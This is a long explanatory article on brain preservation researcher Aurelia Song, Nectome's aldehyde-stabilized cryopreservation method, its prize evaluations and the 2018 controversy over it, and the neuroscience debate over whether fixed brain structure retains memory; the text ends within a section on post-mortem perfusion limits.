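# Aurelia Song (formerly Robert McIntyre) on brain preservation as a bridge to whole brain emulation

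## From cryonics to chemical fixation, 2010 to 2018

Aurelia Song (formerly Robert McIntyre, the name on her older papers) is an American research scientist and the chief executive of Nectome, a company that develops ways to preserve the human brain. She argues that a person's memories and character lie in the brain's physical structure, that chemical fixation can keep this structure from decaying by binding its proteins to one another, and that some later technology will be able to read the structure and bring the person back. Laboratories in the 2010s could test only the claim about fixation, and Song's tests of it won two prizes. The claim about memory rests on neuroscience that is still incomplete, and the claim about later technology is a forecast.

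This structure is largely the brain's wiring. A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. In *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, a talk from early 2018, Song showed an audience with many programmers how to find synapses in electron microscope images by looking for a cluster of tiny bubbles, called vesicles, beside a dark, narrow gap. When the cell signals, a vesicle merges with the membrane and releases its neurotransmitter into the gap, where it binds to receptors on the other side. A synapse's size corresponds to its strength, and synapses change size as an animal learns. A connectome is the complete map of which nerve cells connect to which, and through which synapses. A human connectome includes about 86 billion cells and, by the figure Song gave in the talk, roughly a quadrillion synapses. The Brain Preservation Foundation (BPF), the nonprofit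 that judged her work, put the number of synapses at 150 trillion in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would mean scanning a brain and running a computer model of it detailed enough to behave as the person would. Song compares it to the Visual6502 project, whose members photographed the transistors of a dead microchip, worked out the circuit from the pictures and simulated it well enough to play the old games. She calls emulating a brain the same task at a much larger scale. In the talk, she also pointed out a gap in the analogy. Engineers know what each part of a chip does, but biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades and still cannot simulate the animal, because for most of its synapses they do not know whether a signal excites or quiets the receiving cell.

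Whether a scanned brain still contains a person to emulate depends on what one means by death. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a criterion called information-theoretic death, which occurs when the brain's structure is so damaged that no technology could infer the person from what remains. Doctors declare death when they can no longer restore certain functions, so their criterion shifts as medicine improves, while Merkle's stays fixed. By his criterion, a brain can be dead by every medical test and still hold the person. Song explains the idea with a book cast in clear epoxy. Nobody can open it in the ordinary way, but the ink is still there, and someone could recover the text by slicing or x-raying the block. If a hole in the page has removed a whole paragraph, however, no technology can recover that paragraph.

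### The state of the art in 2014

Cryonics, the practice of storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, goes back to the 1960s. Ice damage has long been a problem for the field, as Song and Dever recount in *Brain Freeze*, a history of cryonics for the magazine *Asterisk*. Single cells survive freezing well, but in a whole organ the ice tears the connections between them. The cryobiologist Greg Fahy, later Song's mentor, pioneered a way to avoid this called vitrification. Tissue loaded with enough cryoprotectant, a chemical that replaces water, cools into a glass-like solid without forming ice. Chemical reactions nearly stop at such low temperatures. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of reactions. By that rule, a century at −135 °C allows about as much chemical change as 19 hours at room temperature.

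So storage worked reasonably well. The damage came earlier, during perfusion, the pumping of fluid through the blood vessels to reach all of an organ. The blood-brain barrier, a tight lining between those vessels and the brain, lets water through faster than cryoprotectants. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a post on a neurobiology blog, gives the osmotic concentration of one cryoprotectant mixture as about 100 times that of blood plasma. Water rushes out of the tissue, and the brain pulls away from the skull and loses half its weight or more. Practitioners came to regard the shrinkage as a sign that the perfusion had gone well. The problem persists. In the experiments behind *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), two mouse brains that took up cryoprotectant gradually ended up at about 45% of normal mass.

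Shrinkage on that scale presses the fine branches of nerve cells together. The wiring might have survived in a distorted form, but nobody could tell from the pictures. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, lists one set of rabbit brains from this line of work as shrunken, with images that are hard to interpret.

Neuroscientists had the opposite problem. They could perfuse an animal with an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, fix its brain within minutes, and get crisp images of small pieces, but they had little reason to keep a whole brain for a hundred years and no established way to do it. Song told her 2018 audience that a fixed brain lasts several years in ordinary fluid storage without much degradation. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that its structure can last many decades, but that some molecules gradually become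 harder for antibody stains to detect. This matters if memory depends on those molecules as well as on the wiring.

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on connectomes, started the BPF. In 2010, with $100,000 from the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, it offered prizes for preserving the whole brain of a small mammal and then of a large one. The brain had to be connectomically traceable, meaning that each synapse could be followed back to the cells it joins in a 3D electron microscope image. The method also had to preserve the brain for more than a century, but the brain did not have to work afterwards. By 2012 two teams had come forward, according to the foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. Shawn Mikula, in Germany, was embedding mouse brains in plastic, and Fahy was using extreme cold at 21st Century Medicine (21CM), a cryobiology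 company in California.

Song had studied artificial intelligence at MIT and was volunteering for the BPF, where she ran the website and raised money. She read up on the competitors and saw that their methods might make up for each other's weaknesses. In early 2014 she wrote to 21CM, saying she knew how to win. She learned on the job there as an unpaid volunteer. She had no training in chemistry or electron microscopy, as she told Begley (2019) for *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*, a profile on the health news site STAT. The BPF states in *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* that it helped fund the experiments. The BPF, which later judged the entry, had therefore both worked with the entrant and paid for some of her research, so the details of the judging matter more than they otherwise would.

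### Fix first, then cool

Song and Fahy published their method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), in *Cryobiology* in 2015. The method fixes the brain, slowly adds cryoprotectant, and then vitrifies the brain. Eric Drexler had suggested this combination in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, but Song discovered this only after she had started. Cryonicists had avoided fixatives because nobody knows how to reverse fixation.

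In the rabbit version, the operator puts tubes into the carotid arteries of an anaesthetised animal and connects them to a pump. The pump first delivers a washout solution, which resembles blood without the red cells. It cools the brain and clears vessels that clots might otherwise block. Song says that up to this point a surgical team could in theory drain the solution, put the blood back and save the animal.

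Then the pump switches to 3% glutaraldehyde, and the animal dies. Song likens the molecule to a pair of handcuffs because it fastens proteins to one another and to the cell's internal skeleton. Within a few minutes, almost all normal decay processes stop. According to the BPF, after an hour of this the brain can sit for days at room temperature without significant change. Its consistency goes from porridge to soft rubber. Concentrated glutaraldehyde can set into a hard plastic, but at 3% it does not form anything large enough to clog a vessel during the procedure. Song told Begley that she had tried some 80 fixatives over five months before this one worked.

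Fixation removes the time limit on adding cryoprotectant. Cryoprotectant is toxic to an unfixed brain, so adding it too slowly degrades the tissue, while adding it too quickly crushes the tissue by dehydration. Cooling slows the poisoning but also slows the uptake. A fixed brain has no living chemistry left to poison, so a pump can recirculate fluid through it near room temperature for as long as necessary.

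Song found that even very long perfusions dehydrated the brain, because the blood-brain barrier still held back the cryoprotectant. She considers this the hardest part of about nine months' work. The recipe needed additives, which she named in her 2018 talk as azide and SDS without explaining them. SDS is a detergent, and detergents break up fatty membranes like those of the cells that form the barrier, so it is presumably the additive that lets the cryoprotectant through.

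Over the following hours, the concentration of ethylene glycol, used as car antifreeze, rises from zero to 65%. Weaker mixtures prevent ice only when the brain cools quickly, and even then they can leave microscopic seed crystals that grow when the tissue warms. At 65%, seed crystals dissolve and the brain can cool as slowly as necessary without ice forming, which is a great help with large brains.

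Finally, the brain goes into a freezer at −135 °C, where it turns to glass, stopping the slow drift of molecules that continues in a fixed but watery brain. To check the result, a technician rewarms the brain, cuts thin slices, washes out the cryoprotectant and prepares the slices like any other fixed tissue. Because the brain is fixed, it would not seriously degrade if the freezer failed and it warmed up for a few days. Moving from rabbits to pigs took more solution and bigger pumps. Song spent seven months building the rabbit apparatus and, she says, one evening designing the one for pigs.

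### The prizes

Hayworth travelled to 21CM's laboratory in September 2015. Song remembers three days of work from dawn until after dark, with Hayworth sealing the samples under tamper-proof stickers whenever he could not watch them. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that on 25 September he and the science writer Michael Shermer, a BPF adviser, watched the whole operation on the winning rabbit. Hayworth saw the brain go into the freezer and come out solid the next day, and he followed all the later processing. *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* records that he was present from the rewarming onward. He looked for ice damage as the brain was cut into blocks and slices, found none, and took the plastic-embedded sections with him.

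Hayworth imaged the samples with a focused ion beam and a scanning electron microscope. The beam shaves a few nanometres off the sample, the microscope photographs the fresh surface, and the process repeats until the images form a 3D volume. The rabbit evaluation took four months. Hayworth surveyed hundreds of regions in 2D images and made three 3D volumes, two in the cortex and one in the striatum, deeper in the brain. For the pig, he picked one location pseudo-randomly in each of four sections, and several further regions gave similar results. Song gives the resolution of the prize scans as 8 and 16 nanometres, but the BPF's posted pig datasets are at 16 and 32. Sebastian Seung, a connectome researcher at Princeton, sat on the judging panel with Hayworth.

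The foundation announced the $26,735 rabbit prize on 9 February 2016 (Wiley 2016, *Implications of the BPF small mammal brain preservation prize*). Mikula's mouse brain had come close to winning, but Hayworth found damage in its core. The foundation announced the $80,000 pig prize on 13 March 2018 in its *Large Mammal BPF Prize Winning Announcement*. The pig's synapses looked as good as those in other glutaraldehyde-perfused samples that connectomics researchers use, and its nerve fibres appeared traceable. The worst flaws were "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

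That is strong evidence, but it comes from very little tissue. The posted pig volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Nobody could scan an entire pig brain at this resolution, so the statement that ASC preserved every synapse is an inference from samples. The inference is reasonable, because the sampled locations were scattered and Hayworth also inspected the larger pieces by eye, but it concerns one prize-winning animal of each species. In 2016 Hayworth wrote in *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* that other researchers should replicate the rabbit result. On the day of the pig prize, the BPF declined to support offering ASC to patients, because a single laboratory demonstration provides too little evidence about quality control.

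Both results also came from animals under anaesthesia, whose blood was flowing until the pump took over. A human patient would have to be legally dead before the procedure could begin, and Song needed years more to find a method for that situation. No one revived any of the brains, either. Hayworth told New Scientist that a working brain "was never the point", a remark the foundation reprints in *BPF in the News*.

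Memory was the larger unknown, and the BPF said in 2016 that it looked forward to a debate about what level of preservation memory needs. In her talk, Song suggested testing preservation methods by teaching five of ten mice to fear something, preserving all ten brains, and asking someone who sees only the brains to identify the trained animals. If the identification is perfect with one method and only somewhat better than chance with another, the first method preserves more of the memory. The test doesn't require decoding what the mice remembered. The BPF's judges had no such test and had not asked for one.

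### "Back up your mind"

By then Song had left 21CM and founded Nectome with Michael McCanna, a former MIT roommate. The Foresight Institute dates the company to January 2016, while Begley dates it to 2015. In early 2018 it was going through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and its website included the line "What if we told you we could back up your mind?"

Antonio Regalado (2018), in *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"*, described Nectome's business in MIT Technology Review the same week as the pig prize. Nectome planned to put terminally ill clients under general anaesthesia, connect them to a heart-lung machine and pump the fixative into their carotid arteries while they were still alive. The company had consulted lawyers about California's medical aid in dying (MAiD) law, which lets terminally ill people end their lives with prescribed medication,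 and believed the service would be legal. The phrase "100 percent fatal" was Song's. Sales were perhaps years away, but people could join a waiting list for a refundable $10,000 deposit, and 25 had done so. One was Sam Altman, a leading figure at Y Combinator, which had put $120,000 into the company. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reported that the deposits totalled more than $200,000.

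The plan followed from the evidence, grim as it sounded. ASC had worked on brains with their blood still flowing, but when Song's team tried it in February 2018 on a woman who had been dead for two and a half hours, they found damage. The evidence did not support the slogan, however, because nobody had shown that a preserved brain contains a recoverable memory, let alone a mind. Nectome had already softened another of its lines from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind."

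Hayworth told Regalado that he would probably choose the procedure himself if he were dying. But he wanted the protocol published in a medical journal before anyone sold it, and he thought Song might already have crossed a line by taking money for a waiting list. The McGill neuroscientist Michael Hendricks was blunter, calling it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with our brain banks.

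The article also mentioned a collaborator, the MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden. Nectome held a grant of nearly $1 million from the US National Institute of Mental Health, and about a third of it was going to Boyden's laboratory. The laboratory was trying to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to many times its size to make small structures easier to see. Boyden had no financial stake in the company. MIT later announced that it was ending the subcontract. Live Science's *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company* gives the date of the announcement as 2 April 2018. The MIT Media Lab cited the scientific premises of Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements, and gave two scientific reasons.

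One doubt was that neuroscientists do not know exactly which kinds of biomolecule must survive for a memory to survive, so they cannot say whether any method of preservation keeps enough of them. The other was that nobody can directly measure or create consciousness, so nobody would know what, if anything, it felt like to be a simulation, even one built from a very detailed molecular map. Only the doubt about molecules bears on preservation itself, because the doubt about consciousness would remain even if every atom of the brain were intact. Experiments could in principle settle the doubt about molecules, and Song's reply is that glutaraldehyde holds the relevant ones in place along with the connections between neurons.

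Song answered by email the next day, telling Live Science that Nectome was in a research phase and that "rushing to apply ASC" would be irresponsible. She wrote that the connectome was a vital first step, and that she had not meant to imply that electron microscope images alone could reconstruct a memory. The website no longer included the line about backing up minds. She also wrote that "we" had never administered embalming fluids to a living animal or human and had no plans to. Nectome itself may not have done so up to then, but the prize-winning rabbit at 21CM was alive when the glutaraldehyde reached it. Her statement that there were no such plans is also hard to reconcile with the plan Regalado had described three weeks earlier.

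She then avoided reporters for most of a year, until she spoke to Begley to correct the record for an article published in January 2019. She said the waiting list consisted of 30 "early supporters" of her research, who had not been promised or offered anything. The work on the dead woman's brain, she said, had been research to improve brain banking, and Nectome's business was preserving long-term memory, "not reading or decoding it". Begley was not wholly convinced that Song's aims stopped at preservation, and Song added that she would be surprised if neuroscientists could not read memories within a hundred years.

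The new caution changed what she worked on. Nectome had moved into a two-room headquarters in South San Francisco, with a staff of three and dishes of the worm *C. elegans*. The worms back up when someone taps their dish. If the taps come once a minute for 20 minutes, and the session is repeated after an hour's rest, the worms stop reacting, which is a simple form of memory. Song planned to label the molecules that change as the worms learn, and then test whether those changes survive glutaraldehyde. This was a direct but very small attempt to answer the MIT Media Lab's question about molecules, and she cautioned that success in worms would not show that everything works.

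## The argument that preserved structure keeps the person, 2018 to 2026

The objection Song hears most often is that nobody can know whether preservation works until someone revives a preserved person, so there is no point in preserving anyone yet. In *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Song calls this the immediate revival objection. She grants that it has an attraction, because anyone who insists on seeing a revival can ignore how brains work and just watch whether the patient comes back. She judges new kinds of quantum computer the same way. But she thinks this standard is too strict for preservation, and that for at least 30 years scientists have known enough to preserve people.

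Her example is the San Diego Frozen Zoo, which Kurt Benirschke started in 1975 to keep cells from endangered animals in liquid nitrogen. Biologists knew by then that DNA carries heredity and that sperm can survive freezing, but nobody had cloned a mammal or invented PCR, the standard way to copy DNA. Song estimates that storing the data from one thorough scan of a human-sized genome would have cost about $200 million. Benirschke froze the cells anyway, and 50 years later people are starting to use them.

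The Frozen Zoo shows that it can be sensible to preserve something before anyone can use it. But Benirschke had two advantages that Song lacks. Biologists could already thaw frozen cells and grow them, so his method had passed a round trip. They also knew the genetic code, which matches each triplet of DNA letters to a building block of protein. As Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?*, neuroscientists agree that synapses are crucial to memory, but not on which of their features, if any, corresponds to the triplet. Song therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on a successful round trip or a known code for memory.

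### Different people, different preserved brains

Song gave an early version of the argument in a talk at the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. According to JohnGreer (2021), a blogger who published notes on the talk, she defined preservation as keeping different things different. She said this does not require understanding them, just as she could preserve Chinese books without being able to read Chinese.

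In 2022 she developed the idea in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, returning to the example of the book cast in epoxy. Two books count as different here if a careful reader can see any difference in their ink, even a smudge or a missing full stop. The epoxy soaks into the pages and sets without moving the ink far enough for anyone to confuse one pattern with another, so different books always become different blocks. Being confident of this requires knowing how ink, paper and epoxy behave and how small a difference a reader can see, but not knowing the language or how to open the block.

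The 2026 post turns this into a formal test by treating preservation as a function *f* from living people to preserved brains. The method is adequate if *f* is injective, which means that meaningfully different people always end up as physically different preserved brains. No two fixations go exactly alike, so each person could end up as any of a range of preserved brains, and the ranges for different people must never overlap. If they did, a future scientist with a brain from the overlap could not tell which person it had come from.

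This condition alone is too easy to meet. No process in fundamental physics destroys information, so even cremation would meet it, with the person's details spread through the escaping radiation. Song therefore also requires the information to stay within a reasonably accessible boundary around the person.

She then defines meaningful differences as those that make two people behaviourally distinct. Someone must be able to tell them apart fairly reliably by asking questions or observing them, and the difference must be stable, repeatable and last longer than 24 hours. Song has memorised a 26-character passphrase, and a copy of her who remembered one letter differently would be distinct from her. A copy who had just drunk coffee would not be distinct, because caffeine wears off within a day. This standard is stricter than the everyday idea of being the same person, since most people are behaviourally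 distinct from themselves a month ago.

The definition is more lenient about a person's last day. In the Long Now talk, Song said that memories that last more than about two hours depend on structural changes at synapses, so the 24-hour limit excludes the very recent memories that fixation is least likely to preserve. She admits that the definition depends heavily on this limit, and defends it by arguing that most people would accept losing a day's memories to a medical procedure. She also deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definition, because she regards it as a question about revival.

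Her 2022 essay applies the test to a single memory. Two identical copies of Song go to a party, where the host introduces herself to one as Alice and to the other as Brittany. A day later, the copies give different answers when asked the host's name. Song says that hundreds to thousands of synapses would have to differ between the two brains to reliably produce different answers. In the 2026 post, she says a typical synapse has a volume of half a femtolitre (a femtolitre is a quadrillionth of a litre) and contains about a million protein molecules. Synapses often double or halve in size when an animal learns, and she estimates that growth by half a femtolitre adds roughly 500,000 proteins, although her figures for a typical synapse imply about a million. At the lower figure, the Alice and Brittany brains would differ by about 50 million proteins if 100 synapses changed that much, and by 500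 million if 1,000 did. Fixation would have to erase all of these differences to fail the test. Song believes that two brains could still be told apart after fixation even if their proteins differed at only one synapse.

### Synapses, fixative and cold

That calculation assumes that the memory is in the synapses. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a 2015 experiment by Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues, described by Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017) in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on the receiving cell. The researchers gave mice a gene for a light-sensitive protein that collects in newly formed or enlarged spines, and trained the mice to balance on a rotating rod. Blue light on the motor cortex then shrank only the labelled spines, and the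 mice lost much of what they had learned. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task left the skill intact. When the mice trained on the rod again, the same set of spines tended to grow back.

UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that 10–20% of the neurons had labelled spines, with about 100 in each. By comparison, the estimate of "hundreds to thousands" of synapses for a name looks low.

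The experiment covers only new memories, however. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, a review, reports that the light disrupted the skill immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi's team suggested that by the second day the label marked spines that had grown spontaneously. A memory that disappears can also return. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory* (2019), researchers used light to switch on Rac1, the protein that had shrunk the spines in the 2015 experiment, in hippocampal cells that had been active while mice learned. When they did this on day 4, the memory faded at once, but by day 7 it had wholly or partly returned, so something had preserved it in the meantime.

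Song also quotes twenty papers and textbooks to show that neuroscientists regard synapses as the physical basis of memory. That is the standard view, but many who hold it are less sure than she is. In *What is memory?* (2016), Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues write of a "clear consensus" on where memories are stored, but their abstract opens by calling the mechanism of memory one of biology's great unsolved problems. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman find that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

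Song next claims that fixation preserves proteins. By her account, glutaraldehyde enters a cell within seconds and turns its interior into a gel in about a minute. In *Proteome, Phosphoproteome, and N-Glycoproteome Are Quantitatively Preserved in Formalin-Fixed Paraffin-Embedded Tissue* (2010), Paweł Ostasiewicz and colleagues compared fresh tissue with tissue that had gone through formalin and then paraffin wax, a harsh process that removes all the water. They found no significant difference in the proteins. The phosphate groups that cells attach to proteins, often to switch them on or off, also survived.

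This is good evidence, though it is further from Nectome's method than Song's summary suggests. She describes the tissue as rat brain, while the paper's abstract names mouse liver. Formalin is a solution of formaldehyde, a different fixative from glutaraldehyde. Ostasiewicz and colleagues also had to break the tissue down to analyse it, so their results show which proteins remained and in what amounts, but not whether the proteins had moved. Song relies on antibody staining for evidence of position. Wilhelm and colleagues (2014) used it to locate 62 kinds of synaptic protein in fixed tissue. They had chosen those proteins for their role in moving vesicles, without regard to how well they survive fixation.

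Song cites a contrary result from Mays (1984), in which liver blocks soaked in glutaraldehyde lost 1.7% of their protein, while blocks in formaldehyde lost none. She suspects a measurement error, partly because tissue fixed in glutaraldehyde glows, and she trusts later work on perfused tissue more. Even if the loss is real, a synapse with a million proteins would lose about 17,000, whereas a synapse gains 500,000 or more when it grows by half a femtolitre. Such a small loss would matter only if the lost proteins carried the memory and left no trace elsewhere.

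Song herself raises the possibility that the proteins could all survive while the wiring changed. In the minute before the gel sets, a neuron might writhe, drop some synapses and form others, and still look normal under a microscope. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) imaged part of a neuron in a living mouse, then fixed the brain and imaged the same neuron with an electron microscope. In the pair of images Song reproduces, the second looks like a sharper version of the first. The same three researchers relied on this kind of comparison again in *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning*, to check that their images of living mice showed spines accurately. They could not see filopodia, the thin protrusions where most inactive synapses sit, so the comparison would miss some changes. It also covers only short stretches of a few cells, but random rewiring on the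 scale Song worries about should still be visible.

A fixed brain has no electrical activity, so preservation can keep memories only if they survive without it. In 2009, Song learned that they can from a teaching session for an MIT neuroscience course taught by Sebastian Seung, who later helped judge her prize entry. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient to between 14 and 20 °C, stop the circulation and operate for up to an hour. Stecker and colleagues (2001) recorded brain activity as patients cooled and saw it fall below what their instruments could detect. Even when the wrist was shocked at 10 to 50 times the normal current, the signals faded before they reached the cortex.

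In *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough?* (2026), Song reports that Stecker and colleagues found 75% of 109 patients alert, oriented and neurologically normal soon after surgery, though the group was very ill and included people who had had strokes. Percy and colleagues (2009) interviewed doctors, lawyers, musicians and others in demanding jobs, along with their relatives, and found "excellent preservation of cognitive function". Interviews could miss the loss of many separate memories, and by Song's own standard even one wrong letter in a passphrase counts. But the evidence does rule out the idea that long-term memory depends on continuous brain activity, because these patients would then have woken with no long-term memories.

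The effects of cold may also show that synapses are not the whole record. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which the spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared on chilling and came back in the same places on rewarming. If spines can do this, something else must have recorded their locations. Song, however, cites other work in which synapses survived the temperatures that surgeons use.

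### Storage outside the synapse

The experiment hardest to reconcile with the standard view comes from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory. According to Hoshiba and colleagues, the researchers trained mice to fear a place and then immediately injected a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The drug kept the synapses from strengthening, and the mice seemed to have forgotten the training. But the researchers had labelled the cells active during training, and when they stimulated those cells with light, the fear returned. At least part of the memory had survived without stronger synapses, perhaps in which cells connect to which, or inside the cells. Hoshiba and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that stronger synapses allow ordinary cues to reach the right cells. The light also supplied some of the missing information, because the label determined which cells it switched on.

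Other researchers look for memory further from the synapse. In *Off the beaten track*, Smythies (2015) reviewed electrical, chemical and allosteric hypotheses (the last concerns protein shapes), hoping to interest readers in them without criticising them in detail. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list candidates that include chemical marks on DNA, ion channels that make a cell easier to excite, the insulation around nerve fibres, and the mesh of molecules outside some neurons. Almost all of these are also physical structures, and fixation should keep most of them. Evidence for them would therefore weaken the BPF's choice to check the connectome more than it would weaken Song's choice of fixative. Allosteric memory would be a bigger problem for Song, because her evidence covers the amounts and positions of proteins but not their exact shapes.

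Her argument would be in serious trouble if some molecule held memories on its own and survived cooling but not fixation. Song says she does not know whether one exists, but she argues that cells store anything important redundantly because their parts keep wearing out. The strength of a synapse depends on its AMPA receptors, the channels that open when neurotransmitter arrives. A synapse has around 100 of them, with a half-life of about 30 hours, yet it can stay stable for years. Hundreds of other proteins replace the receptors and keep their number right, so those proteins carry much of the same information. Someone could still estimate the number of lost receptors from a scaffold protein called PSD-95, or from the size of the synapse. Hoshiba and colleagues support the point about size, since the size of a spine's head correlates strongly with the current through its AMPA receptors.

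This reply works well for any molecule that cells constantly replace, because a record that outlasts its own material needs something to maintain it. But a molecule that cells rarely replace could be the only copy of the record. An estimate of a synapse's strength is also less than a full record, and nobody knows how precise it would have to be to recover a memory.

### What neuroscientists think

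In 2022 Song expressed far less doubt. Her contest essay argued that preservation follows directly from current theories of neuroscience and information, and that anyone who denied this was in effect proposing an exotic new memory system without evidence. If preservation did not work, she argued, the foundations of neuroscience and biochemistry would have to be wrong to the point of fraud.

Two years later Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists. The authors have a stake in the subject: Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, McKenzie does research on brain preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of it. They received 312 responses, 33 from specialists in memory traces and 279 from people whose work had appeared at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3% respectively, but opinions about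 preservation probably had little effect on who replied, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The questions about ASC assumed that the procedure had gone perfectly.

| Statement or question | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular detail | 70.5% agreed |
| Someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, molecules included | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
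| Chance that a brain preserved by ASC keeps enough to decode at least some long-term memories | Median 41% |
| Chance that a static map of the brain, plus recordings from other members of the species, could yield an emulation with the animal's memories | Median 40% |
| The same chance with recordings from the animal itself | Median 62% |

The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave a figure close to 41%. The median was 30% among specialists in memory traces and 50% among the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a roundworm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

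Song could say that these beliefs are inconsistent, since fixation preserves connections and synaptic strengths. She has a point, but "mainly" leaves room for other things that matter. A majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules, and 46.5% thought it would also require recordings of changing brain activity. Most respondents accept the standard theory of memory, yet the typical one gave less than even odds that perfect ASC keeps even some memories, a far lower bar than Song's test. They may be too pessimistic, but they can doubt preservation without believing in an exotic memory system, and Song's 2022 claim was too strong.

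A weaker version of the argument holds up. Someone who thinks that a well-fixed brain has lost its memories should be able to suggest what stored them, and how it could survive deep cooling yet leave no trace in the fixed tissue. Song makes a similar argument in 2026, writing that confidence in a method can go only as far as current science allows. She adds that Nectome's protocol could be invalidated if fixation were found to alter synapses while leaving them looking normal.

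### From different to readable

The survey asked about decoding memories, while Song's test requires only that preserved brains differ. After the Long Now talk, JohnGreer objected to the test, saying he would not call information preserved if nobody can ever read it. Song accepts that a method that encrypted brains would pass her test, but answers that fixation is a local and predictable chemical reaction with no separate key for each person, so brains that are nearly alike in life do not become unrecognisably different.

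That is a convincing reason to think fixation does not scramble a brain. But a scientist might see every difference between the Alice brain and the Brittany brain without knowing which one means "Alice". Experiments on living brains could supply some of that knowledge. The respondents gave higher odds when recordings from the same animal were available, which suggests they expect it to help. In the Long Now talk, Song guessed that retrieving the information in preserved brains would take about 70 years.

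The Brain Preservation Foundation has been trying to speed this up with money. Its *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* (2019) planned four $25,000 awards a year for ten years, for outstanding research offering a glimpse of 22nd-century neuroscience. The prize is partly advocacy, since its stated purpose is to raise awareness that today's laboratory methods might already preserve what is unique to a person's brain. Wright and colleagues' paper was a nominee.

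By December 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, was describing the four annual awards as steps towards a $100,000 grand prize. The prize is for the first team to work out a "non-trivial" memory using only a map of how a brain's synapses connect, according to *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, a post on the blog Preserving Hope. In their survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a password and the route through a maze as examples of such memories. The task is much harder than Song's 2018 test with mice, because the winners would have to work out what an animal had learned, not only whether it had learned something.

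Success would show that the preserved structure holds one particular memory and that someone can read it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be present in a form nobody yet understands. The grand prize was still unclaimed in December 2025. In The Transmitter's recorded panel *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, researchers from Google, the Allen Institute and elsewhere were still discussing whether anyone could decode a memory this way.

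## Making preservation work after death, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Song could fix a brain well only by starting while the heart was still beating. Nectome once believed that California law would let it treat dying clients this way, but Song now says that no end-of-life law anywhere allows it. Under medical aid in dying (MAiD), patients take the medication themselves, and a preservation team can start only after someone has declared them dead. Song chose to change the method rather than try to change the law. By her count, changing it took nine years, compared with nine months for ASC.

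The obstacle is ischemia, the lack of blood flow that begins when the heart stops. The brain's smallest vessels soon start to close. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review, lists several causes: material stuck inside the vessels, swelling of the cells around them, contraction of the cells that wrap them, and breakdown of the vessel walls. Resuscitation doctors call the result no-reflow, because restarting the circulation does not bring blood back to every region. Fixative travels through the same vessels, so a region behind a blocked vessel gets none and keeps decaying while the rest of the brain is preserved.

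*How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of how well fluid flows through the brain after its blood supply has stopped for different lengths of time. All four authors work for organisations that preserve brains, two of them for Nectome. In one of the rabbit experiments they describe, carbon particles filled the whole brain after less than 5 minutes of ischemia. Small gaps appeared by 7.5 minutes, and by 15 minutes about half the brain did not fill. Carbon particles can clog vessels, so these figures may exaggerate the problem, but the decline with time is consistent. The gaps are also patchy, because resistance drops wherever fluid flushes out the old blood. Those regions then take most of the flow, leaving even less for neighbouring regions still full of thick blood.

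### From two hours to twelve minutes

Song first thought that the window for preservation might last about two hours after death. In that case she could have worked with hospices, letting clients die in their own time and starting the procedure afterwards.

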